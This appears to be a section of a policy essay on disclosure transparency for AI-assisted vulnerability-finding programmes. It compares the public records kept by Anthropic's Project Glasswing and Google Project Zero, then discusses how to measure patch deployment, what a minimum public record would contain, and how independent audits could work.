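The last complaint matters most, and outsiders still can't settle it. Once Anthropic has sent a report, the ledger lists the date of discovery but not the date of the report, which is when the 90 days begin.

Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so some delays may be justified, but Anthropic should record each extension and the reason for it. Garrity also called the ledger "a meaningful first step". He could find these problems only because Anthropic had published enough to check.

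### Announcing that a report exists

Google's Project Zero names the affected product much earlier. Since 29 July 2025, it has announced each report within about a week of sending it (Willis, 2025). The announcement gives the vendor or project, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis mainly wanted to alert downstream companies, which may otherwise not hear that a supplier has a fix they need to pass on.

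The public can also see which vendors have missed their deadlines. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed 44 open reports within their deadlines, 57 closed reports and six overdue ones, five of which concerned Google's own products. Anyone can calculate from the table that the median time to fix the closed ones was 42 days, but the same calculation isn't possible with Anthropic's entries for unrevealed findings.

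Google Project Zero (2019), an FAQ that the team has kept up to date, also lists all ten cases in which Google extended a deadline, including Meltdown and Spectre, for which it allowed 216 days. From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws by the deadline or within a 14-day grace period.

Willis described the early announcements as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That still holds for a product as large as Windows, but not for libparcel, because a model has only one small library to search. The two volunteers might also have to answer anxious questions from users while trying to write the fix. The scanner maker would benefit from an early announcement only if it remembered that it had copied libparcel into its product.

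Programmes could therefore name large products early and withhold the names of small projects until a fix is ready. For libparcel, a ledger could show the hash, the report date and the deadline. Anyone could then see whether the programme had met the deadline, without learning which library to search.

### Counting installed patches

In its open letter, Akrites promised to measure its success "in patch deployment, not publication". That is the right aim, but deployment is harder to measure. Anyone can see when a project publishes a patch, but users don't tell libparcel's volunteers when they install one.

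Project Zero's records show how difficult it is to find out when a fix reaches users. For each closed report, the team tries to record the date when the first known user's device received the fix. It doesn't know this date for 46 of the 57 reports. For the other 11, the date is the same as the date of the fix, probably because those vendors send updates directly to users.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025) describes a case in which Samsung fixed a flaw in its image software on 7 October 2025, but the first phone model known to have the fix did not get it until 28 October. That date applies only to that model, and many owners presumably updated later.

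Akrites could ask its members how many of their machines have a patch. This would be useful, but it could overstate how widely the patch is installed. Suppose members run a million copies of libparcel and update 95% of them within two weeks, while everyone else runs four million and updates 40%. Akrites would report 95%, although only 51% of all copies had been updated. It should publish the number of machines it counted and who owns them.

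Internet scans can provide some information about outsiders, as they did for PHP, but they can't detect a library inside a hospital scanner. Package sites can count downloads, but one company may download a library once and install it on 10,000 machines. Akrites will probably have to combine several rough estimates. It should also avoid publishing figures so detailed that attackers could tell which sectors were slow to update.

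Saini suggests that vendors publish two other measures, which would be easier to collect: the time between a member receiving a repaired version and the fix reaching the public code, and the share of findings that lead to an accepted upstream fix. No vendor publishes either. Chainguard has said that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, but that figure doesn't show how many were fixed upstream or how long the public waited.

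### A minimum public record

Every joint programme could publish the following without describing an unfixed flaw:

| Subject | What to publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rules | How the programme chooses members and software to scan | Before it starts |
| Early recipients | How many organisations of each kind heard early, and how long before the public | After each release |
| Conflicts of interest | Which early recipients sell a product that repairs or blocks the flaw | After each release |
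| Leaks | What got out, when, and what the programme changed | Once users have a fix |
| Missed deadlines | How many reports are overdue, and why | Every month |
| Time to fix | The share fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days, by severity | Every month |

Some programmes already publish some of their criteria for choosing partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic chose about 150 new partners in June. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but the announcement doesn't specify them, so a company that Anthropic turned away would find it hard to tell whether it was too small or not secure enough.

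Google Project Zero states that other Google teams normally get no early access to its reports, except for flaws in software that Google itself has to fix. The rule addresses a conflict of interest, since Google relies on much of the software that the team examines and giving it a head start would be tempting. Making the rule public helps the team refuse requests for early access and lets outsiders hold Google to it.

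Suppose the volunteers receive the libparcel report on 4 January and release a fix on 25 January. The public record might show that the fix took 21 days, that four distributors and one cloud company were told a week early, and that one of the distributors also sells a hardened version of libparcel. The hospital's suppliers or a rival of the cloud company could then ask why they weren't told early too.

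Small counts in published figures can help attackers. If a monthly table lists one overdue critical flaw in medical software, for example, attackers know where to start looking. Until fixes are available, the programme could merge any category that has fewer than ten cases into another.

### Who should check it

A programme that writes its own record can leave out whatever embarrasses it. Akrites, for example, chose experts from its own members to audit its platform, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These auditors have more reason to look for security holes than for signs that members are getting special treatment.

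The six security firms that review Claude's findings work for Anthropic. Their severity ratings were within one level of Claude's in 97.9% of 1,868 cases. Garrity found much less agreement between Claude and maintainers. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. This gap is a reason for an auditor to consult maintainers as well as the people the programme pays. It isn't evidence that the firms are biased, because the two comparisons use different findings and maintainers apply rules that Claude doesn't know about.

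An audit can be small. The auditor could pick 60 closed cases at random from the public ledger, ask the programme for the record behind each hash, and ask the maintainers when they got the report. The programme couldn't choose which cases to show, and altering a record would change its hash. If the programme had hidden a missed deadline in 5% of cases, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 45% if it had hidden them in 1% of cases.

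At four hours a case, an audit would take one person six weeks. An engineer could check dozens of new findings in that time, so one or two audits a year are probably enough. The auditor should examine decisions after the programme has made them, because users could wait longer for protection if an outside body had to approve every list of early recipients.

Open cases are riskier to audit. If auditors leak any given secret once in 5,000 days on average, an auditor holding 60 reports of unfixed flaws for ten days would have an 11% chance of leaking at least one. For most open cases, the auditor could check only the dates and the list of recipients. If the technical details matter, such as when a reporter says the programme wrongly rejected a flaw, the auditor could read that one report on the programme's premises.

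Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme in April, suggested that "an independent, third-party body" might eventually be the best home for such large security projects. The body would bring together private and public organisations, and it would have the advantage of taking decisions about early access away from a company that sells the model.

But a body with public members would take time to set up, and if it held the reports itself, it would give attackers another store of secret flaws to target. Its public members might include agencies that also want to use those flaws. If it ran the programmes, it would need an outside auditor as much as Anthropic does.

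A smaller body would be safer and quicker to create. It could set a common format for the public record, appoint auditors, and hear complaints from maintainers and from organisations that a programme refused to tell early. It would not need to store details of unfixed flaws. The programmes could fund it through a fee fixed several years ahead, so that none could cut its funding after a critical report. Its first audits could cover flaws from 2026 that maintainers have already fixed and made public.
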